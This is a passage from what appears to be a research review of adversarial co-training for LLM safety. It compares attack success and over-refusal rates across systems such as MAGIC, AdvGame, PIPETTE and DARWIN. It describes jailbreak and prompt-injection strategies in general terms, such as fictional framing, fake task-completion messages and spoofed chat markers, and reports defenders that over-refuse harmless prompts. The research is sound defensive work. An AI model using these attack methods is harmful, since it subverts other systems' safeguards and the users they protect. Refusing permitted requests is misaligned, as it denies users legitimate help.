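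Both studies tested their defenders on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble jailbreaks. The table gives the ASR on the harmful prompts and the share of harmless prompts that each defender answered.

| System and base model | ASR, defender only | ASR, both learn | Harmless answered, defender only | Harmless answered, both learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 53.6% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
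| Self-RedTeam with added SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | 19.8% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 28.1% | 68.0% | 95.6% |

Self-RedTeam's ASR is lower when both sides learn, but MAGIC's is higher. In every row, the version with the lower ASR also answers fewer harmless prompts, so some of each difference may come from the defender being more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. A fairer comparison would adjust the defenders to refuse the same share of harmless prompts before comparing their ASRs.

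The amount of over-refusal that accompanies a gain in safety varies a lot. In the first row, co-training lowers the ASR by 16 points, while the share of harmless prompts the defender answers falls by less than 3 points, which is hard to explain by caution alone. In the last row, training only the defender lowers the ASR by 25 points but also raises its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 28 points. MAGIC's figures for Llama are also uncertain, because its main results give the co-trained defender an ASR of 14.7% instead of 28.1%.

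Wen and colleagues attribute their result to the attacker's second task, which is to make harmless requests look dangerous. As the attacker gets better at this, the defender can't succeed by refusing everything suspicious. They also trained a Qwen defender without an attacker, using plain harmful and harmless requests. Its ASR on WildJailbreak was 2.4%, the lowest of any Qwen version, but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. It had learned to treat disguise itself as a reason to refuse. On XSTest, where the harmless requests aren't disguised, it answered 99.6% of them.

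Self-RedTeam's training curves, which average eight runs, show the same pattern as CoDeL. The defender trained on stored attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, while the self-play defender improved more slowly against its changing opponent. On WildGuardTest, another public set of disguised harmful prompts, the self-play defender had an ASR of 17.2%, compared with 27.6% for the defender trained on stored attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the latter had overfitted to those attacks.

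They also trained an attacker against a frozen defender, and its success rate stayed high. But only about half of its rewrites still matched the original request in being harmful or harmless. CHASE's reward penalises this shortcut, which can make a high success rate against a frozen defender overstate the attacker's progress. The problem affects CoDeL's rise to 66.2% less because CoDeL counts an attack only if the agent carries out the specified harmful action.

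### AdvGame's two models and pairwise judge

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that this mixes conflicting goals and that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models and updates both at every step instead of alternating between them in rounds.

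At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender gives two answers to each. A judge model picks the better answer instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at assigning numbers. Both models then train on these comparisons with a DPO-style method. Paulus and colleagues generate the answers with a running average of each model's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the current weights, and they found that this made training more stable. DPO allows this because it can learn from answers that a slightly different model wrote, whereas GRPO is designed for answers from the current model.

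AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting a useful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. The game is not zero-sum, because if the attacker won whenever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. An attacker's rewrite that changes the meaning of the request automatically loses to one that preserves it.

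In an idealised version of this game, where training can set the answers to each prompt independently, Paulus and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium. It does not guarantee perfect safety, however, because a penalty of strength β keeps each model close to its starting point. The standard solution for such an objective gives the defender

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

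where π_ref is the starting model and *R* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. If a safe answer earns Δ more than an unsafe one, training multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by e^(−Δ/β), which is small but never zero. Suppose half of the original answers to some prompt are unsafe and Δ/β is 3. At equilibrium, about 5% are still unsafe, and a user who tries ten times has a 38% chance of getting at least one. A weaker penalty lowers that risk but lets the defender drift further from its original abilities.

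Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame's defender is both more helpful and harder to attack than earlier defenders, including Self-RedTeam's. But AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its reward, judge, training method and weight sharing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. MAGIC also uses separate attacker and defender models and beats Self-RedTeam, but it adds an SFT stage for the attacker.

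### Larger defenders

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single training budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which predates all four systems, warned that such experiments support only limited conclusions. A larger model, or more computation for either side, could change the attack success rate drastically. The paper also cited research on image classifiers in which robustness improved with more computation, but scale alone did not solve the problem.

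In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 defenders of two sizes and attacked both with the same methods, a small test of the effect of model size. The methods include GCG, which uses the defender's gradients to search for a nonsense suffix, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies that have worked. The figures are ASRs per behaviour on HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | 7B, original | 7B, after MAGIC | 14B, original | 14B, after MAGIC |
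|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6% | 13.4% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 44.7% | 22.8% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 31.9% | 21.9% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 49.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% | 42.2% | 18.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 79.1% | 30.3% |

Before adversarial training, the larger model was safer against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN but no safer against GCG or AutoDAN-Turbo. Training then removed 62% of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes on the larger model and 27% on the smaller one. For GCG, it removed 49% on the larger model and 74% on the smaller one. Training was therefore not consistently more effective at either size. Each size had a single trained defender, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The comparison also favours the larger model, because PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo used a 7B model to write the attacks against both sizes.

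*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that the benefits of size were uneven and depended on the attack. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters against two attacks, GCG and JailBroken. The models did not differ in how many rounds of adversarial training they had, so the result concerns only size.

Yang and colleagues give reasons why larger models could be either more or less vulnerable to prompt injection. Larger models may be better at noticing when a task has gone off course, but they also follow instructions more readily, including plausible ones from an attacker. CoDeL's defenders had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so its results can't show which effect is stronger.

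### Attack compute against defence compute

Two defenders with the same ASR at one attack budget can differ greatly at a larger one. For example, an attacker might break 20% of behaviours on each defender at a given budget, but 80% on one and 30% on the other with ten times that budget. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore plots risk against the computation an attacker has used, in a common unit so that attacks with different kinds of query can be compared. It cites *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* as part of the evidence that more attack computation predictably improves attacks, while increasing model size does not reliably improve robustness.

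MAGIC's multi-turn test is a simple example of a larger attack budget. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a request over several messages, tried ten strategies for each of 158 behaviours. Training lowered the share of strategies that worked from 50.7% to 43.0%, but an attacker who tried all ten still succeeded on 85.4% of behaviours, down from 94.9%. If each strategy had an independent 43% chance of working, that rate would have been over 99%. It was lower because failed attempts clustered on certain behaviours, which the defender protected much better than the rest.

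Computation can also make each attempt better, and how an attacker directs its search can matter as much as how many attempts it makes. In CoDeL's frozen-defender run, experience stored in the tree raised the ASR per attempt from 27.3% to 66.2% with the same search budget each round. When the search ignored how long the agent took to obey, the ASR levelled off near 51%.

As a baseline, the failure-mode model's inverse law implies that doubling the developers' search doubles the attacker's work, because the ASR remaining after *T* attempts by the developers is proportional to 1/*T*. If the ASR instead fell as 1/*T*^*k*, doubling the search would multiply the attacker's work by 2^*k*. With *k* at 0.5, developers would have to search four times as much to double the attacker's work. Measuring *k* requires training defenders and testing attackers at several budgets each, which a single co-training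 run can't do.

Even if *k* were 1, developers and attackers would face different costs. Developers pay for their search once and protect every conversation, but an attacker can reuse and share a working jailbreak until developers fix the weakness. Developers also pay for more than the attacks. In a full CoDeL run, about 2,000 calls to the attacker model cost roughly $20, but the run also occupied eight A100 GPUs for 14 hours, mostly to run and train the defender and judge the results.

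Defending models can also use more computation when they answer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites work suggesting that this reliably improves robustness. A reasoning model might therefore become safer between rounds simply because its developers let it reason for longer, so a fair comparison of rounds has to keep both the computation used to answer and the attack budget fixed.

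## Measurements of how varied the attacks stay

Rewarding an attacker for success can lead it to repeat the kinds of attack that already work, which leaves the defender with fewer kinds of failure to learn from. Researchers call this diversity collapse. Several studies from 2026 measured it, and one also tested whether more varied attacks produce a better defender.

### How a reward for success narrows an attacker

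GRPO makes an output more probable if it scores above the average of its group. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a share *p* of the group succeeds, the advantage formula reduces to

$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks on one behaviour. Two use a fictional framing and succeed, while the other 14 use other strategies and fail. Each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes fiction more common. Once 12 of the 16 attacks use fiction and succeed, each success has an advantage of about 0.6 and each of the four failures about −1.7, so training mainly suppresses the other strategies. When all 16 use fiction and succeed, every advantage is zero, and the attacker gets no reward signal to return to other strategies.

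Strategies that work can disappear too. Suppose fiction succeeds 60% of the time and translation 50%. If the attacker uses each for half of its attacks, the average advantage is about +0.10 for fiction and −0.10 for translation. If it uses fiction for 90% of them, the figures are +0.02 and −0.18. Translation still succeeds half the time, but its average advantage is now further below zero.

An adapting defender might reverse this, but only if it learns to resist fiction while the attacker still writes some translated attacks. Translation would then become the better strategy and receive the positive advantage.

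### AdvGRPO and its weakness on DAN prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported that the attacks' diversity collapsed in AdvGRPO, their co-training system for jailbreaks. They first trained only the attacker, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so that it would be capable before co-training began. They then trained it with a Qwen2.5 7B defender, alternating between the two every 10 steps for up to 500 steps. The attacker's reward depended mostly on how fully the defender's answer served the harmful request, and partly on whether the attack was coherent and kept to that request.

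The table shows the ASR on four public prompt sets. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from AdvGame's developers.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% | 85.9% | 23.7% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 22.0% | 36.6% |
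| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 2.0% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 1.7% | 24.0% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO removed about 75% of successful attacks on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and 93% on WildGuardTest, but only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender did worse on DAN because it had trained on too narrow a range of attacks. AdvGame removed 74% of successful attacks on DAN, so these prompts are not especially hard to train against. But AdvGame also uses a different reward and training method, and nobody has compared how varied the two systems' attacks were, so the suggested explanation is plausible but untested.

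Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next word. The first rewards uncertainty when entropy drops too low. It was hard to tune, since raising the reward's maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. The second, OPEFO, rescales the training updates so that the ones raising entropy balance the ones lowering it.

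Three attackers trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, one without a remedy and one with each of the two remedies. Each then wrote eight attacks per test behaviour. Two of the measures in the table concern variety. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the attacks overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. Embedding distance measures how far apart the attacks are in meaning, so a higher score means more variety.

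| Measure | No remedy | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward increased variety slightly and lowered ASR by 10 points, while OPEFO changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks. With either OPEFO or no remedy, the attacker nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy reward, it also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still hid the request inside an innocent fictional or professional scenario.

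Entropy is a poor target because an attacker can word a single framing in thousands of ways without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead. Their comparison has no figures for an untrained attacker, so the two variety scores cannot show how much training reduced variety.

### Attack diversity over 12 rounds

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, by Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, provides that baseline. Tava co-trained a Qwen2.5 14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender in three runs of 12 rounds. Each round updated the attacker twice with GRPO and the defender once with DPO. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded.

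After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 behaviours kept out of training. An encoder converted each attack into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares the spread of these attacks with the spread before training:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here *d_b*(*u*) is the average distance between pairs of attacks on behaviour *b* after *u* attacker updates, and *d_b*(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 at the start to 0.137 after the last update, which gives an ADR of 0.60. Before training began, Tava set an ADR of 0.75, the loss of a quarter of the original spread, as the threshold for reduced diversity.

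The table shows each run's three planned checks, for which Tava drew fresh attacks. The last two columns give the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the untrained defender.

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | First attempts, untrained attacker | First attempts, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
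| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

Training at first made the attackers in runs 1 and 2 more varied. ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second update in run 2. By the end, the attackers in all three runs had lost 37 to 39% of their variety.

The attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from 4.2% over the first three attacker updates to 40.1% over the last three. An attacker with little variety makes a defender look stronger than it is only if the defender learns to resist the attacks that remain. This lightly trained defender did not, so the attacks became more successful even as they became less varied. The attack success rate alone would not have shown that variety was falling.

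Tava ended training after seeing some of the results. The decision was partly due to budget, but it came after the 22nd attacker update, when ADR was clearly below 0.75 in every run. ADR fluctuates (in run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point can exaggerate the final drop in ADR. The general decline doesn't depend on the stopping point, because ADR fell fairly consistently over successive updates, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 in each run.

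Part of the loss also comes from attacks getting longer. Before training, long attacks on the same behaviour were already closer together than short ones, and by the end the average attack was 1.2 to 2.1 times its original length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADRs rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This is still a loss of about 30%, but the uncertainty intervals now extended above the 0.75 threshold.

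Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Run 3 ended with a more even mix, with 32% hypothetical framing and 30% invented backstories. It still lost as much spread as the other runs, so much of its narrowing would not show up in a count of families.

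### Tracing the cause

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava repeated the experiment in three versions to look for the cause of the drop in diversity. The first co-trained the attacker and defender as before, the second froze the defender, and the third halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava ran each version once, for 24 attacker updates. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the untrained defender.

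| Version | ADR, update 12 | ADR, update 24 | First update with ADR below 0.75 | Successful attacks, update 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 16 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 19 | 53% |

The attacks became less varied even when the defender never changed, so an adapting defender does not cause the collapse. Retraining the defender seems to have delayed the collapse without preventing it, by about six updates, though the length of the delay is uncertain. The first two attacker updates used identical settings in both versions because the defender had not yet been updated, but the ADRs already differed by 0.16. By update 24 they differed by only 0.03, about the normal variation between runs.

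Halving the learning rate kept the attacks more varied, partly because the attacker had learned less. When Tava compared attackers at a point where 40 to 60% of their attacks succeeded, the attacks were less varied with the halved learning rate than with co-training. The average ADR was 0.71 to 0.75 with the halved learning rate, 0.87 to 0.93 with co-training and 0.64 to 0.68 with the frozen defender.

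The evidence suggests that the reward makes attacks less varied, because training that favours successful attacks also favours similar ones. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous update had succeeded.

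In the last four updates of the co-trained run, 83 to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. The way this opening took over is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest succeeded 52% of the time. The common opening had a clearly positive average advantage in updates 9 to 14. In updates 17 to 21, its average advantage was near zero, while that of the other attacks was between −0.12 and −0.18. By then, training had stopped reinforcing the common opening and was making the other attacks less likely, even though about half of them worked.

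Tava ruled out the limit of 512 attacks per update as the cause of the narrowing, because the sampled attacks were as varied as the full set. Unusually large updates weren't the main cause either, since the attacker trained at half the learning rate made almost none, and its attacks still became less varied. But Tava never changed the reward, so the study cannot prove that the reward is responsible. It also relied on one judge, without human checks. If that judge too often counts answers to fictional requests as harmful, the attacker may partly have learned what the judge scores as harmful rather than what is harmful.

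Whether a study finds a collapse in variety can depend on how it measures variety. When Tava counted the three-word phrases shared by attacks on the same behaviour, the measure stayed within 4% of its starting value in every run, because the attacks shared few such phrases to begin with.

### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defender

Tava did not test the defenders on held-out attacks, so these experiments do not show what harm the lost variety does. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that harm for prompt injection. They compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two systems that train an attacker with GRPO against a fixed agent. To keep the attacks varied, RL-Hammer can reward differences in wording or embedding distance, and PISmith rewards entropy.

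He and colleagues ran each attacker for 250 steps on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and saved every successful injection. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.8% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then trained copies of the agent on each attacker's injections, using SFT or reinforcement learning, and did the same with Llama 3.1 8B.

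The trained agents were tested on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo against three attacks not used in training. ChatInject uses stored text that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat. TAP and a genetic search, which adapt to the agent, had about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the ASR for whichever of the three attacks did best, with the number of pairs where it succeeded in brackets. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

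| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3 4B, SFT | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defender in three of the four set-ups. The widest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 8 task pairs out of 40. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of −1 to 41 percentage points for the difference, so chance could explain it. Because both agents faced the same 40 pairs, results for each pair would allow a more precise comparison. In the other three set-ups the gap is one or two pairs. The evidence is too weak to show that PISmith's attacks are worse training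 data, but they were clearly not better in proportion to their number.

He and colleagues attribute the result to attackers that reuse a few strategies on more and more tasks. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker could satisfy a diversity reward by changing letter case, rewording an attack or adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith reduces its entropy reward once the attacker succeeds often enough, so successful attackers are encouraged less to explore.

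### PIPETTE's strategy dictionary

PIPETTE's attacker earns a reward for finding a new strategy. To recognise new strategies, He et al. have a language model read each successful injection and explain how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. One strategy is to tell the agent that its current task is finished and then give it another. An encoder turns each explanation into a list of numbers, and these lists become the columns of a matrix *X*.

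The next step finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce the explanations:

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The columns of *D* are the basic strategies, and Γ gives how much of each appears in each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many strategies at once, so most entries of Γ are zero. The resulting dictionary can describe an injection that combines two known strategies without treating the combination as a third strategy.

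To score a new injection, the system finds the dictionary entries that best match its explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely those entries account for the way the injection works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating is the explainability score, ES. The attacker's reward for variety is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success}\times(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

where success is 1 or 0. A successful injection that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra, and one with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing however strange it is, so the attacker can't gain by writing nonsense.

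The variety reward gives GRPO a training signal even when every attack succeeds. If all 16 attacks in a group succeed, the success reward gives each of them an advantage of zero. If 15 of those attacks repeat known strategies and one uses a new strategy, the variety reward, which the system standardises separately, gives the new attack an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.3.

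He and colleagues regularly rebuild the dictionary, adding strategies it does not yet represent well and keeping the old ones. Without the additions, the attacker could keep earning the reward by repeating one new strategy, and without the old entries, it could earn the reward again by returning to earlier strategies.

One test of whether the attacker was exploring measured how well each system's discoveries explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the systems had trained on. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. PISmith's score stayed flat or declined after its early discoveries. The score depends on a language model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker had trained on rewards from the same kind of score.

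The trained agents provide better evidence. Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four set-ups, with 15 successful attacks in total, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's collection and 43 for PISmith's. This advantage did not come merely from the agents doing less, since Llama completed 29.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks after SFT on PIPETTE's attacks, compared with 15.5% and 16.5% after SFT on the other two collections. It had completed 40.2% before any training.

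Variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. On Llama it succeeded at least once on 41.1% of the training tasks, compared with 25 to 27% for the other attackers. Its defenders were therefore trained on attacks that covered more tasks as well as more strategies. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, and they do not claim that variety explains the whole gap.

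### How PIPETTE trains the defender

PIPETTE trains an agent to complete its user's task despite prompt injection. Before acting, the agent reasons about whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It first learns to do this by imitating examples that the original model wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. A judge model also scores whether it made both checks.

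A single reward for a long task doesn't show the agent which step went wrong. PIPETTE adds a score for each token *y* (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes after reading an injection:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid \text{context},\,z^{+})}{\pi(y\mid \text{context},\,z^{-})}$$

Here π is the agent's own probability for the token, *z*⁺ is a note telling it to ignore the injection, and *z*⁻ is a note telling it to obey the injection. The developers can write these notes because they planted the injection themselves. Suppose a token that begins an unauthorised payment has a probability of 2% with the first note and 60% with the second. Its score is about −3.4, so training makes the token less likely. A token that continues the user's task would usually score above zero.

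He and colleagues tested the complete system on 40 AgentDojo task pairs with two adaptive attacks. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model.

| Model and defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% |
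| Qwen3.6 27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, original training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The improvement on the two larger models is far too large to be due to chance. Completion of ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 92.8% on Qwen3.6 and from 50.5% to 49.5% on GPT-OSS. Under attack, Qwen3.6 completed 87.5 to 90% of its users' tasks, down from 97.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, so a stronger attacker or a larger budget might raise the attack success rate.

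Most of the drop in ASR on Qwen3 4B came from PIPETTE's attacks and the basic reward. With these alone, the ASR of ChatInject over a larger set of 420 task pairs fell from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the two checks lowered it to 2.4%, and adding the token scores lowered it to 1.4%. The checks and token scores had a larger effect on usefulness, raising the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

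### Earlier ways to keep attacks varied

Rewarding strategies is a more recent way to prevent collapse than *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which is now mainly of historical interest. Rainbow Teaming made attacks compete only with others of their kind. It kept a grid of prompts, with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model altered existing prompts to fit chosen cells, and a judge kept the more effective prompt for each cell, so a very successful attack framed as fiction could never displace the best attack in another style. But researchers have to list the styles in advance, so the grid preserves variety only among kinds of attack they already know about. PIPETTE's dictionary instead grows as the attacker finds new strategies.

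*Active Attacks* (2025) created variety by periodically training the defender on the attacks found so far, which lowered the reward for those attacks and pushed the attacker to find different ones. In theory, an adapting defender should have this effect, but only if its training is strong enough to stop the old attacks. In Tava's co-trained run, where the defender's training was light, old patterns kept working and the attacks still became less varied.

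### How much of the shrinking gains this explains

Diversity collapse can explain why later rounds gain less only if attacks become less varied as attackers train, training on less varied attacks produces weaker defenders, and the loss of variety happens by the time the gains shrink. The first condition has good support for attackers trained with GRPO and rewarded only for success. The second has moderate support from PIPETTE and from CHASE's ablation, in which training on one family of attacks transferred poorly to others.

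The third is doubtful. In Tava's three original runs, ADR first fell below 0.75 in round 5 or 6, and in two of them training had at first increased variety. In CHASE, MTSA and the Llama series of SEAS, the proportional gains were already smaller by round 2 or 3. Rounds differ in length between systems, so an attacker with longer rounds might collapse in fewer of them. AdvGRPO's attacker had trained for up to 200 steps before it was used against the defender, so its attacks may have lacked variety from the first round. To show whether the two decline together, a study would have to measure both the variety of attacks and the defender's resistance to held-out attacks after every round, and none has.

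Other causes could produce the same pattern. Under the failure-mode model, gains shrink even if the attacks stay equally varied, because the remaining weaknesses are rare. The attacker may also be too weak. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started co-training with an untrained attacker, the defender soon dominated, and its average ASR on DAN after training was 29.4%, compared with 22.9% when the attacker had trained beforehand. With three runs of each, the difference is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, but it fits their finding that a larger attacker produced a better defender.

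How the defender is trained can matter as much as the attacks. With PISmith's attacks, changing from reinforcement learning to SFT lowered Qwen's worst-case ASR from 47.5% to 12.5%, a bigger change than any that He and colleagues got by switching to another collection of attacks. Shrinking gains might therefore come from a training method that makes poor use of the attacks, even when the attacks are varied.

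A direct test would run two series of training rounds with the same number of attacks per round, reward variety in only one, and test every defender on held-out attacks. PIPETTE trains its attacker and defender only once each, so it cannot make that comparison. According to He and colleagues, a second round might be hard to start because an attacker restarted from the original model would rarely succeed against the hardened agent. Without successes to learn from, even an attacker rewarded for variety could fail to improve.

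## Tests with attacks from outside the training loop

Most of the results so far come from developers who attacked their own models and chose the attack methods, the number of tries and the judge. Other researchers have since attacked some of these models with methods not used in training, and their success rates were often far higher than those the developers had reported.

### DARWIN against MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment

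*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests its attacker on four released jailbreak defenders, three from MAGIC and the round 2 defender from Wang and colleagues' *Lifelong Safety Alignment*. The attacker has a pool of 200 strategies, some collected from public sources and some derived from others in the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model that is never retrained applies them to each harmful request. If the target resists one strategy, the attacker adds a second on top, and then a third. It keeps a record across requests of which strategies work well after which others.

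The attacker may send up to 60 queries per request. GPT-4o grades the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which means the answer completely fulfils the request, counts as a success. In the averages below, a failed attack counts as 60 queries.

| Defender | ASR per behaviour, up to 60 queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 12.5 |
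| Lifelong Safety Alignment, RR | 92% | 20.6 |

The larger query budget explains only part of the difference from the published results. Wang and colleagues' newest attacker succeeded on 7% of behaviours with eight tries at each. If every DARWIN query had the same independent chance of success, a 92% success rate within 60 queries would imply about 4% per query, or 29% within eight. That is still four times the published figure, although the requests and judges differ. The budget hardly matters against MAGIC's 7B defender, because the attacker needed fewer than three queries on average.

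The comparison favours the attacker in one respect. A strategy enters DARWIN's pool only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, the model MAGIC's developers started from. The attacks were therefore selected to work on Qwen models, and they did best against the two Qwen defenders.

The test also lacks an undefended model, so it can't be used to measure how much the defenders' training had helped. The 80% rule allows a rough estimate. If the selection test allowed one try per request, a strategy picked at random would need at most 1.25 queries on average against the original Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 2.8 against MAGIC's version. Training may therefore have more than doubled the number of queries needed, but the attack still succeeded on every behaviour. Qi and colleagues used two sets of requests in their main experiments, HarmBench and AdvBench, and do not specify which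 one they used for these four defenders.

The judge may also be lenient. Against GPT-5.5, DARWIN earned the top grade on 93.7% of HarmBench behaviours, but the mean StrongREJECT score was only 0.53. The successful answers therefore averaged at most 0.57, which is low for answers that are supposed to fulfil a request completely. Qi and colleagues report no StrongREJECT scores for the four hardened defenders, whose answers might be vaguer still, as CHASE's became. They did have a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrade the answers from their main experiments, and DARWIN's success rates changed by at most one point.

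None of these objections comes close to explaining a rise to over 90%. Two of DARWIN's authors, Tianhang Zheng and Chaochao Lu, also worked on MAGIC, so there is little reason to suspect that a rival team ran MAGIC's defenders badly.

### New strategies from outside the loop

Qi and colleagues also trained DARWIN-Guard, a separate filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it for 20 rounds of 500 examples, nine-tenths of them harmless, while the attacker's pool grew from 50 strategies to 200. They then tested saved versions of the filter on 30 strategies from attack families that neither side had used.

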